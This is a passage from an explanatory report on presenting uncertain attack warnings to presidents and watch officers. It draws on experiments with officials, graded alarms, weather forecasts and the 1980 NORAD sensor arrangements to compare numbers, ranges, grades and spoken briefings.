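One group of 199 officials considered only a hostage rescue with middling odds. On a seven-point scale, numbers lowered their average support for the rescue from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials also considered a drone strike and aid to a foreign army. Numbers lowered their support for the same version of the rescue by a similar amount, 0.92 points. Across all the scenarios, their support fell by only 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant.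 Among 1,458 online volunteers, the overall fall was 0.45 points.

The results do not support the fear that numbers encourage officials to act. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mainly from one story. Part of the effect may come from clearer communication, if officials who read "likely" assumed a chance well above 65%.

The second experiment was less favourable to numbers. People estimated the probability of 35 statements, most of them factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven verbal terms, particularly if they were poor at the task. So it may be better for officers to choose a term from a fixed list and for the president to see the range of probabilities it represents.

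Training may help too. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence in a study of 1,894 national security officials. The benefit may not last until a crisis, however. Friedman also points out that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct such errors.

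### Graded alarms and weather warnings

A graded alarm has at least two levels, such as "possible" and "probable". Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded and single-level alarms, which people used while handling a second task. With the graded alarm, people trusted the system more, followed its alarms more often and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check the underlying data. With the single-level alarm, checking the data took more attention away from the second task.

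Grading each alarm by how sure the machine is lets people save their effort for the doubtful ones. That would help watch officers who deal with many signals a day, but a president would probably hear only one. West Point cadets also gave more weight to a well-tested adviser than to one still in testing. Any benefit depends on the grade being right. If a model is overconfident about an unfamiliar signal, its grade would encourage officers to relax when they most need to be careful.

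Weather forecasting is a useful source of evidence on numerical warnings because forecasters can check their probabilities every day. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide whether to treat roads for ice over a series of simulated nights. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature, and they lost less trust when forecasts were wrong. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that adding a probability improved decisions and compliance with advice, but modestly reducing false alarms had no significant effect.

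A forecast of a 30% chance of ice is not wrong just because the night stays warm. For the same reason, an officer who reports a 1% chance of attack can keep some credibility after a false alarm. But people in these experiments made decisions for many nights and learned from the results, which is practice no president will have.

### Choosing a display for someone with minutes

| Display | What it offers | Main danger | Evidence |
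|---|---|---|---|
| One number | A figure to compare with a threshold | It hides the base rate and how soon the figure may change | Good for repeated weather decisions; mixed for officials |
| A range | A sign of how uncertain the estimate is | Readers may pick the end they already believe | Some readers misunderstand ranges |
| A grade | Speed | People disagree about what "high" means | Good in laboratory tests of alarms |
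| Each sensor's report | A view of any conflict | Sensors that share a fault appear to agree | Helped officers in June 1980 |
| Missing reports | A reason to wait or to doubt | Someone must work out correctly what is due | No direct test |

A single alarm from the invented sensor would need a probability range of 1% to 91%, because so much depends on the base rate. That range would accurately show a president that the alarm alone cannot settle the matter, but it would give little help in choosing what to do. Ranges also need explaining, since Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found that some people who saw a range for the day's highest temperature mistook its lower end for the overnight low.

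Counts are often easier to understand than percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors problems about what a positive medical test meant. The doctors reasoned correctly 10% of the time when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used counts of patients. An officer could use counts to tell a president that only about one alarm in 101 would be real in peacetime.

A display can show each sensor's report only if the reports arrive separately. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the coastal Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four main command posts. All other sensors, including the northern radars that track intercontinental missiles, sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. The other three posts could check NORAD's report against the satellite data but not against data from those northern radars.

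The most useful summary for a president probably gives the estimated probability of an attack, the sensors behind that estimate and the time of the next report. An officer might say, "The satellites indicate an attack. Radar won't be able to detect it for another four minutes. We put the chance that it's real at about even, and the radar report should settle it." That takes about fifteen seconds to say. The watch officer needs the fuller, sensor-by-sensor display.

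#### Whether uncertainty slows people down

A president with seven minutes might lose time over such details or ignore them, and there is some evidence for both concerns. Numbers made officials more willing to wait for information in the hostage rescue. Hurried people also look only at what seems most important, which may be the word "attack". In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), showing an AI's confidence in each answer helped people judge when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

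When a radar report is four minutes away, the display should make a president more willing to wait for it. The display should also show when the last sensor has reported, so that nobody waits for more evidence.

The risk that a president will ignore the details is harder to dismiss, because no published experiment has tested these displays on leaders who have only minutes to decide. That risk is a good reason to keep the spoken report short and explain its terms beforehand. In a routine briefing, a president could ask what "high confidence" requires and what past reports with that grade turned out to be.
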